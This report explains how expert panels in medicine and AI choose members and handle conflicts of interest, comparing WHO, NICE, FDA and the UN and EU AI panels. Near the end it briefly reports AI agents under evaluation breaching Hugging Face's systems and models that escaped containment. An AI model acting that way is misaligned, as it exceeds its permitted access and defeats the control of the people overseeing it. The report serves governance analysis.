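# Expert panel membership and conflict-of-interest disclosure in AI safety standards

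## What do expert panels decide, and what is a conflict of interest?

Governments, medical societies and standards bodies often ask panels of experts to answer technical questions, such as which patients should have a test, how a manufacturer should check a product or how dangerous a new technology is. Whoever convenes a panel chooses its members and usually asks them to declare their interests, meaning ties such as shares in, consulting fees from or a job with an organisation that stands to gain or lose from the answer. Medicine has been working out rules for this for more than four decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has expert panels too, and in both fields the people who know the subject best often work for, or have taken money from, the companies that the panel's conclusions will affect.

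### Five kinds of panel

Medical guideline panels turn research into recommendations for care. According to *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, a guideline should draw on a systematic review and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. In a systematic review, reviewers find and appraise the relevant studies using methods they fixed beforehand. Doctors may depart from a guideline when a patient's case calls for it, but some recommendations create legal obligations for insurers. *Socioeconomic and Geographic Differences in Mammography Trends* notes that US federal law requires insurers to cover in full the preventive services recommended by the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel.

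A regulatory advisory committee advises a public authority, which makes the final decision. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration can ask outside experts to vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but it doesn't have to follow the vote.

Technical standards committees write specifications that define how to test a product, what to record and what terms mean. Companies mostly follow standards by choice or because their customers insist. The law can give standards more weight. In the European Union, for example, a product that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law.

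Groups that draft codes of practice work closer to legislation. They turn a broad legal duty into specific steps that companies can sign up to, as in the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models. A company that declines to sign must still meet the legal duty.

Scientific assessment panels describe what the research shows. They don't set standards, but other bodies build on their work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the best-known example, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI that will synthesise existing research in annual reports. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes how such panels must address governments' concerns to avoid being ignored, but lose scientists' trust if governments steer them. On climate, governments help to frame the questions and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the experts keep control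 of the assessment. An assessment binds nobody, but a standards committee may later use its account of a risk as a starting point, so the panel members' interests matter too.

### Why evidence does not settle a standard

Expert panels do more than report facts, so even a good literature review cannot replace them. On breast cancer screening, for example, two panels made different recommendations from much of the same evidence. In April 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Breast Cancer* recommended a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74. A month later, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care published a draft, *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024), which was still not final in April 2026. It suggested no systematic screening for women aged 40 to 49, but said any woman who wants screening after hearing about the benefits and harms should be able to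 have it. The Canadian panel took its comparison of screening schedules from the American review.

The 2025 commentary *Earlier screening, better outcomes* cites American modelling in which starting screening at 40 instead of 50 averts 1.3 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women screened. The harms are mostly false alarms and overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble. For screening every two years from 40 to 74, Healio (2024) reported modelled lifetime totals of 1,376 to 1,540 false-positive recalls per 1,000 women (a woman can have more than one) and 12 to 14 overdiagnosed cases. Those totals cover the whole span of screening, so they overstate the harms added by the first ten years. Even with exact figures for those years, a panel would have to judge how many false alarms one averted death is worth, because no trial can measure that.

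The Canadian panel made this judgement unusually visible. Its working group, with patients and outside experts, agreed that the smallest important difference in deaths would be one per 1,000 women over ten years. The combined estimate from seven randomised trials of screening women in their forties was 0.13 fewer deaths from any cause per 1,000, or about one in 7,700. The panel judged this to be little or no difference. A panel with a threshold of one in 10,000 could have judged the same estimate to be an important benefit.

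Values explain only part of the disagreement. The American panel had moderate certainty that screening from 40 to 74 brings a net benefit, while the Canadian panel rated the certainty behind its own advice very low. The Canadian thresholds covered ten years, and the American models covered a lifetime. But panels also rely partly on judgement to decide how much certainty to require before recommending something and how far ahead to look.

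The gap between evidence and decision is wider for AI. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name) to reduce the system's risks until what remains is "acceptable". The Act gives no figure. Suppose tests showed that a hiring system wrongly rejected two in every 100 qualified applicants, and three in every 100 from one ethnic minority. The tests could establish both rates, but not whether the difference is tolerable or whether the system should be compared with a faultless one or with the human recruiters it replaces. For the most capable models, a panel may have to decide what chance of helping someone build a weapon is low enough, when even the estimate of that chance is unreliable.

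AI systems also differ from mammography in who bears the risk. A woman deciding about screening weighs a benefit and a harm that both fall on her. With an AI system, the company that profits is often not the one at risk, so the level of risk considered "acceptable" can differ considerably depending on who decides.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2009 report on the subject, provides the most widely used definition. A conflict of interest is "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement or actions about a primary interest. The primary interest is what the work is meant to serve. In medicine, that includes the welfare of patients and the integrity of research. For a panel on AI safety,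 it is the safety of the people AI systems affect. Secondary interests include income, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends or students. Most of these are legitimate, but they become objectionable when they carry more weight in a professional decision than they should. There is no numerical threshold for undue influence.

Conflicts of interest are an old concern. *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions* recounts that in seventeenth-century France, Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert barred churchmen and members of parliament from any activity in the water and forests jurisdictions. It also points out that a person can have several interests without having a conflict. For example, a cardiologist who owns shares in a chip maker has a financial interest that has no bearing on a panel about heart drugs but would matter on a panel about AI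 hardware.

A conflict of interest is a situation that creates a risk of bias, whether or not the person's judgment is actually affected. An expert who owns shares in a company may still vote against it, and having no ties doesn't guarantee that an expert is right. Saying that a panel member has a conflict therefore doesn't accuse them of bias, and they don't need to defend themselves by insisting that money would never sway them.

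Conflict-of-interest rules look at a member's interests rather than at their motives or the quality of the decision. According to the National Academies, outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most people affected by a decision cannot assess its quality, and those who can may discover an error only after it has done damage. Many decisions, such as whether to screen at 40, are also close calls with plausible reasons on either side, so people accept the outcome partly because they trust whoever made it. The rules therefore serve public confidence as well as sound judgement, since a panel that reaches the right answer may still fail to persuade people if industry money makes them distrust it.

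The National Academies judge the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, when the relationship is long or close, and when the person has wide discretion. Several years on a company's scientific advisory board is therefore a more serious conflict than one speaking fee, although even small gifts can influence recipients without their noticing. The potential harm grows with the number of people affected and shrinks when somebody independent reviews the decision. By these criteria, panels that write guidelines or standards deserve particular care, because they have wide discretion and one document can affect millions of people.

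### Financial, non-financial and institutional interests

*Understanding “interests”* lists payment for services, speakers' fees, paid board membership, paid legal representation and ownership of company shares as financial interests. Most rules concentrate on financial interests because, according to the National Academies, they are not necessarily more corrupting than ambition or friendship but are easier to measure and therefore to regulate fairly.

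Non-financial interests include personal relationships and rivalries, religious or political beliefs, reputation, and loyalty to a school of thought or a published position. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) found that most writers on the subject accept that these interests can create conflicts, but they disagree about how to handle them. Experts tend to have such interests because people who work in a field for decades form opinions, collaborations and enmities there, and someone with none of these probably knows little about the field.

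Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, think the category has become far too broad. They offer three tests. First, a conflict should be possible to eliminate, at least in theory, as when a researcher sells shares. Training in economics fails this test because a researcher can't undo it. Second, the bias should run in a predictable direction, as it does with a sponsor's money. A desire for fame doesn't meet this test, since a scientist can find fame on either side of a question. Third, a conflict can influence far more than one person, as when an industry funds much of a field. Bero and Grundy count friendship and marriage as conflicts because they pass the first two tests. Beliefs and disciplines fail, and Bero and Grundy argue that treating them as conflicts excludes people from panels for having a point of view, while others who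 also have one are considered neutral.

The tests distinguish a person's shares from their training well enough, but they are less help with a job at a campaigning organisation. Bero and Grundy list an employer's policy positions among ordinary interests, yet an employee can resign, and it is usually obvious which way the employer would like the panel to lean. This matters in practice because many people who work on AI safety are employed by organisations with a declared position on how strictly governments should regulate AI.

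Institutional interests take two forms, one of which belongs to the body that runs the panel. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) gives the example of a professional society that accepts a company grant to develop a guideline. Around the same time, the American Psychiatric Association reported that medical companies supplied about 28% of its annual income. These conflicts are hard to police because the officials who would have to question the money are often responsible for raising it.

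The other form comes from a member's employer. In *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues (2026) use a framework in which an institution's interest counts when the member knows of it and it may influence them. The interest need not involve a gift or a grant. For example, a hospital that sells mammograms earns more if a guideline extends screening, and a radiologist on its staff may know this. In AI, a firm that audits models would gain from a standard that made audits compulsory, so such an interest can favour stricter rules as easily as looser ones. Haarmann and colleagues add that no definition of conflict of interest is generally accepted, which is one reason panels can ask their members quite different questions.

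### Balance, disclosure and management

Choosing a balanced membership, disclosing interests, and managing them are separate measures, though discussions of panels often confuse them. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025) distinguishes them. A person with strong opinions may serve on a committee if new evidence could still change their mind, though the Academies may need to appoint others with contrasting views. A person with a financial conflict may not serve unless nobody else with the necessary expertise is available and free of conflicts. The policy handles past ties and published positions through disclosure.

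Balance is a property of the panel as a whole. A mix of disciplines can supply knowledge that any one of them lacks, and members with different leanings can challenge each other's assumptions. But members from different disciplines don't always have different leanings, since the same industry could pay a panel's lawyer, engineer and economist. Even employees of rival drug companies, who may disagree about whose drug is better, may agree that patients should take a drug.

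Disclosing a tie to the convening body lets it assess the tie and decide what to do. Public disclosure also lets readers decide how far to trust the result, and may make experts think twice before accepting money they would have to explain. The National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, another chapter of the 2009 report, calls disclosure essential but insufficient. After disclosure, it says, the institution should evaluate the tie, eliminate or manage any conflict, and then check that the person has kept to the plan. Some critics think even disclosure goes too far, because it draws attention from the merits of the work to the biography of its author. Bero and Grundy fear instead that institutions will treat a completed form as a reason to do nothing more.

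Management changes what the member may do or own. The member can withdraw from a discussion (recusal), give up a vote, sell an asset or leave the panel. Unlike the other two measures, management can remove the interest or keep it from affecting the decision. It can also make the panel lose knowledge, so some bodies grant waivers, which formally permit a member with a conflict to take part. Management depends on disclosure because an interest must be known before anyone can manage it.

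An engineer who has left an AI developer but still owns its shares may sit on a committee that is writing safety tests for its models. If the committee appoints a consumer advocate, the engineer's arguments meet some opposition, but she keeps her shares and her vote. If she declares the shares publicly, readers of the standard can take them into account, but she still votes. If she sells them, she no longer has that financial interest, but she keeps the habits of thought she acquired at the company, so the committee still needs the advocate to challenge them.

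## How do medical panels choose members and handle their interests?

An organisation convening a panel to write a guideline on heart failure drugs could draw on four main rulebooks. The Institute of Medicine published standards for guideline producers in 2011, and the Guidelines International Network, an association of producers, added nine principles in 2015. Both are voluntary. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a handbook for its own guidelines. The second edition dates from 2014, and in 2025 the page of WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* listed an update as under development. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2025) has a policy for its own advisory committees. The Institute of Medicine's standards have been especially influential, though *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* argues that medicine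 has changed enough since 2011 to require a reassessment.

### Scope and nominations

Organisers first settle the guideline's scope, meaning the questions it will answer. At WHO, a steering group of staff members drafts each question to specify a group of patients, a treatment, an alternative and the outcomes to compare. Panel members later comment on the draft and rank the outcomes. The scope determines which interests will matter, and it is also where bias can first enter. A panel that compares a new drug with a placebo and ignores a cheap older drug may reach a conclusion that favours the new drug, even if it interprets every trial correctly.

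A guideline's funder may want a say in those choices. The Institute of Medicine bars funders from any role in development but doesn't forbid commercial funding. It describes a guideline on severe sepsis that was largely funded by the drug company Eli Lilly, and many of the panel's members had ties to the company. Critics thought the panel had undervalued the evidence for standard treatments and neglected the side effects of Lilly's drug, but the panel defended its reading of the trials. WHO's staff manual prohibits commercial funding, even if it is indirect.

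WHO suggests a panel of 10 to 20 people, balanced by gender and drawn from every region likely to use the guideline. They should include specialists, the health workers who will apply the advice, people with the condition and, ideally, someone trained in guideline methods. An economist can join when cost matters. Members serve as individuals and receive only their expenses. The Institute of Medicine recommends training patient and consumer representatives to appraise evidence so they can take a real part in the discussion.

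The choice of members can determine a panel's conclusions in advance. WHO warns of "committee stacking", in which people with a particular view choose members who share it. It suggests an open call for candidates but doesn't require one. NICE does advertise for members, and one notice (NICE, 2025) offered three-year terms, up to ten years in total, on its standing committees, which handle one topic after another.

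### What candidates declare

Candidates declare their interests before they are appointed. The Guidelines International Network calls for standard forms but leaves details such as money thresholds to each guideline producer. The other three rulebooks are more specific.

| | Institute of Medicine | WHO | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Current and planned activities | On its standard form, the past four years for payments and research support | The past 12 months, plus interests known to be coming |
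| Minimum value | None set | US$5,000 for an investment; US$1,000 for non-monetary research support | None set |
| Family and associates | Financial interests of family members | Spouse or partner, and children | Close relatives, close friends and business partners |
| Non-financial interests | Publications and research grants directly related to a recommendation | Studies in the evidence under review, firm public positions, ties to advocacy groups | Clear published opinions, relevant trials, senior posts, lobbying |

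The thresholds are largely a matter of convenience, and WHO concedes that no evidence supports a particular sum. Candidates may need to go back further than NICE's 12 months if, for example, they helped to develop a treatment under review or wrote a study that the committee will probably consider. The Institute's phrase "current and planned" leaves less room for past interests, so a consultant whose contract ended last month could argue that it doesn't cover the fees.

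NICE also lets candidates leave some things out of their declarations. Having the disease, or a relative with it, doesn't count as an interest, so a heart-failure patient doesn't have to declare the condition. Members don't have to investigate their employer's dealings with industry, but they must declare any that they could reasonably be expected to know about.

Candidates fill in the forms themselves, and even honest ones can forget a fee. NICE therefore tells its appointing teams to look at published research and at Disclosure UK, the drug industry's register of payments to health professionals and organisations. WHO staff compare the form with the candidate's CV and ask about anything unclear.

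### From interest to conflict

Somebody must then decide which interests amount to conflicts. NICE asks whether a reasonable person would think that an interest impairs, or could appear to impair, the member's judgement. WHO discourages the phrases "potential conflict" and "perceived conflict" because they suggest that the conflict isn't real. It grades a conflict's severity by likely influence and possible harm, the Institute of Medicine's 2009 criteria.

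At WHO, the officer in charge of a guideline decides with the head of the department how to handle members' interests, and can consult the ethics office. NICE's staff can refer unusually hard cases to two non-executive directors and a director from outside the team. The Guidelines International Network recommends that an oversight committee both write and apply the rules.

WHO gives three examples of conflicts that clearly rule a candidate out: owning more than US$5,000 of shares in a company whose product the panel will consider, holding a patent on a product it may recommend, and having a spouse, partner or child who works for the manufacturer. Officials have more discretion over other ties. They should consider limiting the role of someone who has recently worked, consulted or spoken for an interested company, received research money from one, written a key study, or led a major research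 programme on the treatment.

WHO and NICE differ on company research grants to a member's employer. NICE classes such a grant as an indirect interest, and the member usually declares it and stays. WHO knows of no evidence that these grants influence people less than personal payments do, so it considers restrictions in either case. NICE's distinction is easy to apply, but it may be too lenient on a professor whose staff and next promotion depend on the grant. NICE uses "indirect" for benefits to somebody other than the member, while the Guidelines International Network uses it for interests such as academic advancement or standing in the community.

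### Appointing members and a chair

The Institute of Medicine recommends that panel members have no conflicts of interest whenever possible, and that members with conflicts be a minority. WHO also limits them to a minority, which would allow seven on a panel of 15. The Guidelines International Network asks guideline producers to make every possible effort to avoid members with direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts. It also says that nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

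NICE sets no cap on the number of members with conflicts, but it won't appoint anyone whose interests would probably exclude them from more than half of the committee's discussions. This policy suits standing committees, whose topics change from month to month. It gives less protection than a rule limiting conflicted members to a minority if many members have ties to the same company and the committee discusses that company's drug.

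The Institute also expects members and their families to sell any investments that the recommendations could affect. Members should not serve on the advisory boards of companies with a stake in the recommendations or take part in their marketing. Selling investments doesn't remove conflicts that come from published opinions, so when WHO and NICE need people with strong views, they try to also appoint others who disagree.

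The rules are strictest for the chair, who steers the discussion and, at NICE, helps decide what happens to other members with conflicts. NICE wants a chair with no conflicts. The Guidelines International Network asks for one with no direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts. If that is impossible, a co-chair without conflicts should lead the panel. WHO requires a chair without financial conflicts and advises against anyone with strong views about the treatments. It suggests a specialist in guideline methods, who is less likely to have defended a particular drug in print.

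NICE is stricter still about committees that write a single guideline. Their chairs may have no direct interest, financial or otherwise, in the treatments or services the guideline covers, so a clear published opinion is enough to disqualify a candidate. For standing committees, NICE automatically excludes only people with direct financial interests in developing, making or marketing products the committee may consider. It handles most other interests meeting by meeting, and the vice chair takes over where necessary.

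### Meetings, votes and publication

Members update their declarations at every meeting. The Institute of Medicine also wants each member to explain to the others, before work starts, how their interests could affect particular recommendations.

How NICE handles an interest depends on whether it is "specific", meaning that it concerns the matter on the agenda. A member with a specific financial interest normally leaves the room for that item, unless the interest has ended and the member can no longer benefit. NICE can also choose partial exclusion, which lets members share their knowledge but keeps them out of the decision. It makes some allowance for doctors with private practices when their absence would leave the committee short of clinical knowledge. A surgeon whose income depends on how many of the reviewed operations are performed would be less likely to be allowed to stay than one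 who does a few private sessions alongside similar public work.

WHO's staff manual and handbook differ slightly on how to treat members who have a conflict of interest over part of a guideline. Under the manual, WHO excludes them from that part of the discussion and withholds the related papers. The handbook also allows a milder option, in which they join the discussion but do not help draft the recommendation.

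WHO panels generally work by consensus, often without a formal vote, and the steering group must plan beforehand what to do if they can't reach it. A persuasive member can shape a consensus long before any vote, so having to leave the room early restricts a member more than giving up a vote does.

WHO publishes a summary of members' interests, and what it did about them, in the finished guideline. Its review committee won't approve a guideline without this summary. The disclosure forms stay confidential. One model summary in WHO's handbook describes an expert who owned more than US$5,000 of shares in the maker of an antiviral drug and was absent from the discussions of antivirals. She should not have been on the panel, because WHO lists such a shareholding among the conflicts that preclude membership.

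NICE publishes a register of members' interests for each committee on its website and records in the minutes what it did about each interest. NICE's *Indicators Advisory Committee Interests Register* (2025) lists one member's post as chair of a local mental health group with the comment "declare and participate". The published registers leave out the level of funding, so readers can't tell a small speaking fee from a large one. A member who deliberately hides an interest may face referral to a professional regulator.

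### Committees that advise regulators

In the United States, the law sets many of the rules for committees that advise regulators. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. The Act sets no quotas and doesn't define balance, so people can disagree about whether a committee meets the standard, as they did when the health secretary replaced the entire federal vaccine committee in 2025.

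The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reserves some seats for particular interests. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the charters of the two committees that review opioids each provide for 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. Each committee may also have a non-voting member who represents industry and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest requirements. In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed.

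Most members become temporary federal employees, so they are subject to a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It forbids them to take part in a matter that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or business partner. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The statute also covers the interests of a member's employer. FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) explains that this applies even if the member has no personal involvement in them. A grant to a hospital can therefore disqualify a doctor who works there but earns nothing from the grant. The statute covers only financial interests, so a published opinion can't disqualify a member under it.

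FDA committee members report their interests on a confidential form before each meeting. Unlike NICE, the FDA relies on what members declare. Its officials told GAO that they regard other sources as unreliable or not directly relevant. If staff find a financial conflict, the member steps aside or the agency considers a waiver. The law allows a waiver if the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of those services. A separate authorisation covers relationships that might only look like a conflict, such as a close friendship with someone whose company has a product before the committee.

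The FDA must publish the nature and size of a waived interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. It gives the size as a range, such as $25,001 to $50,000. If it learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it may publish as late as the day of the meeting. Members who won't accept publication can't take part. A waiver may let a member speak but not vote.

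In January 2025, an FDA committee considered an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA granted a waiver because it needed the member's expertise and considered the holdings insubstantial, at less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. Waivers are uncommon. For the 17 other drug committees, GAO reported 2,566 invitations to meetings, 123 recusals and 51 waivers from June 2018 to September 2024. The cancer drug committee received 24 of those waivers.

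Outsiders can't easily check the FDA's reasoning about panel members' financial conflicts. Until 2019, the agency published guidance with ten steps for judging them. It then withdrew the document for revision and had not replaced it by March 2026, although a 2012 law required it to issue guidance. It also keeps members' declarations confidential, except for the interests it waives.

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, discloses much more than the FDA. Its online database of experts includes their declarations of interests and CVs. The agency classifies each declaration as showing no interests, indirect interests or direct interests. It then considers the kind of interest, how recent it is and the role in question to decide what the expert may do. Patients in Europe can look up ties that led to no restriction, which the FDA would normally keep private.

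### A cardiologist applies

Suppose a cardiologist applies to join the heart-failure panel. Eight months ago, a drug company paid her $3,000 to give a talk about its new heart-failure drug, which the panel will consider along with several others. She also leads a trial of the drug, which the company funds through a grant to her hospital. Last year she wrote an editorial arguing that doctors should try this drug first. She owns no shares in the company.

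Under the Institute of Medicine's standards, the trial gives her a financial conflict and the editorial gives her an intellectual one. She might not have to list the speaking fee on the disclosure form, since it is neither current nor planned, but she would have to give up any further talks that amounted to marketing. The Institute would prefer to use her as a consultant or a reviewer of the draft. If the panel couldn't do its work without her, she could join as long as members with conflicts were a minority and she first told her colleagues how her ties might influence her. The standards don't specify whether she could vote.

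WHO would want to know about her talk, the company's research money and her academic work on the drug, and it lists all three as reasons to consider limiting an expert's role. The US$5,000 threshold wouldn't help her, because it applies to investments and not to fees. None of WHO's three examples of clearly disqualifying conflicts fits her, but it advises that people with financial conflicts should generally not be members. WHO would most likely turn her down politely, perhaps with an invitation to comment on the draft. If officials did admit her, they would probably keep her out of the recommendation on this drug.

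NICE is the most likely of the three to appoint her. The grant goes to her employer, so on its own it would require only a declaration. The fee is a direct financial interest in a drug under review. She could argue that the fee is in the past, but the company is still paying for her trial, so it is harder to claim that the relationship has ended. NICE might ask her to leave when the drug came up, or let her stay to answer questions if nobody else had her expertise. The editorial could lead to a similar restriction. She would probably pass the 50% test because she could participate fully in discussing the other drugs, though she might well fail it on a panel that considered only this drug.

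She could not chair the panel under any of these rulebooks. NICE would rule her out even without the company's money, because its examples of unsuitable chairs include a heart-failure specialist who has researched and published on the subject.

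## How are the named expert panels on AI chosen, and what do members declare?

Medical guideline producers can borrow rules that others have tried out for years, but expert panels on AI are newer, and each works mainly under its own founding document. Two of the four bodies described here are standing scientific panels, one at the United Nations and one in the EU. The other two are the group that led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the team behind the International AI Safety Report. Their rules differ most on whether people who work for AI companies can serve and whether the public can see what members declare.

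### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Anyone could apply. The Secretary-General recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied during the five-week open call, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat.

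The resolution calls for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. The Secretary-General is also to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. UN employees can't serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

Governments argued for months about who should choose the experts. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* summarises a May 2025 draft that gave this task to a committee of 20. The Secretary-General would have appointed half of the committee, and governments would have nominated and elected the other half. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The next draft, released on 4 June, was less detailed, according to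 CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. It dropped the committee and left the list of experts to the Secretary-General.

The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), issued in June, only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The third revision, later that month, required them to, as does the final resolution. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality or independence, both when they are nominated and, if appointed, throughout their term.

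The duty to disclose became stronger in the later drafts, but the description of what to disclose was shortened from "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts to "all conflicts". Under the National Academies' definition of a conflict, the two versions cover roughly the same things. But a candidate who believes that only actual bias counts could leave out a good deal under the shorter one.

The two-member limit also changed. The third revision allowed at most two members of the same nationality. In July, a fourth revision from the United Nations instead allowed at most two with the same affiliation, which would have permitted a dozen Americans from different universities but only two people from Google. The final resolution has both limits.

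Both limits now have some effect. On the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, China, Germany and the United States have two members each, as do Princeton University and ETH Zurich. But a limit on affiliation only stops a single employer from dominating. Several companies that share an interest in, say, lighter regulation can still each have members. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms, which the UN's page lists as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Others run or have founded smaller companies. For example, Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS.

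The Institute of Medicine and WHO would tolerate a minority of conflicted members, and four in 40 is well below half. However, they would also count consulting fees, research money and shares, which a list of job titles doesn't show.

During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. Under this proposal, each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. The resolution adopted neither idea. It allows working groups and informal consultation with outside experts, and sets no limit on members with industry ties.

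### Objections to the UN panel

The General Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. They were approved 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the US representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The objection was mostly to the UN having such a panel at all, and the summary of the speech mentions no individual member.

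Ukraine's representative objected to Russia's nominee, saying that the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN's page describes the only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, so he appears to run part of the bank's AI work rather than the bank itself. He would still have to declare that tie under any of the medical rulebooks. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine couldn't oppose one without withholding its support from the other 39.

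The resolution doesn't specify who reads members' disclosures, whether the public may see them, or what happens when a member reports a conflict. It has no equivalent of NICE's exclusions or the FDA's waivers. According to the UN's FAQ, the disclosure requirement and members' service in a personal capacity keep the panel's advice impartial, but neither can reassure outsiders who don't know what members disclosed.

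In July, just after the UN panel's first report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* after finding no declarations of individual members' interests in it. They said this was not evidence of capture by industry, but was the reason the panel needed itemised disclosure. They want the panel to publish a full declaration for every member and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. The UN's page on the members briefly describes each person's posts and achievements but includes no declarations.

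They also criticised how the panel reports its funding. The resolution invites governments, companies and foundations to support the panel through voluntary contributions, which must be public. The July report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It doesn't give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind, so readers can't tell a donor that paid for one meeting from one that paid for most of the staff. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that no donor's support can be tied to a particular piece of work.

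The critics also have ties, which their article discloses. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can consider these ties when judging the argument, and the critics want the panel to disclose enough for readers to judge its work in the same way.

Another dispute concerns the UN panel's rules of procedure. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution without specifying how the panel should settle its working methods. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules, including the conflict-of-interest policy. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both write and administer the rules, so nobody outside the panel decides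 how strictly it treats its members.

After the vote in February, the United Kingdom urged members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still calling for a published method. They also said it was unclear whether governments would filter the panel's reports, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. According to the FAQ, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval, which partly resolves the question.

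According to Oweke, governments did not want to give the secretariat's work to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN bodies. The office and its head nevertheless coordinate the secretariat, which includes staff from two other UN agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work because the office has its own policy mandate. The FAQ says the secretariat doesn't direct the science.

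These gaps began to matter more in September 2026, when the panel assessed a particular company in its first thematic brief. The brief examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, and warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta each have an employee on the panel. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and the other two compete with OpenAI. The resolution does not require any of these employees to stay out of such a brief.

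Four days after the brief appeared, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the ties were to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. It isn't obvious which way such ties would push the panel. The brief is so critical that it hardly looks like a favour to OpenAI's backers, though an investor in a rival might welcome it. Itemised funding and published declarations would let readers see which companies a donor or member had a stake in, but wouldn't settle which way the panel was pushed.

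### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's panel is closer to enforcement than the UN's. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). A majority of members can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model. The member leading a task can ask the office to demand information from a company if a third of the panel supports the request. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after a special meeting in October 2026, members contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. A member with a financial stake in either company would have had a conflict of interest in helping to question it.

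Article 68 of the Act establishes the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. Experts apply through a public call, and the Commission appoints them. Governments have no vote, although a public authority can vouch for a candidate's expertise. The Commission asked applicants for a doctorate or equivalent experience in subjects such as model evaluation, cybersecurity or the measurement of computing power. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the first 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve for two years and can be reappointed. Suitable applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, so the Commission can replace a member without another call.

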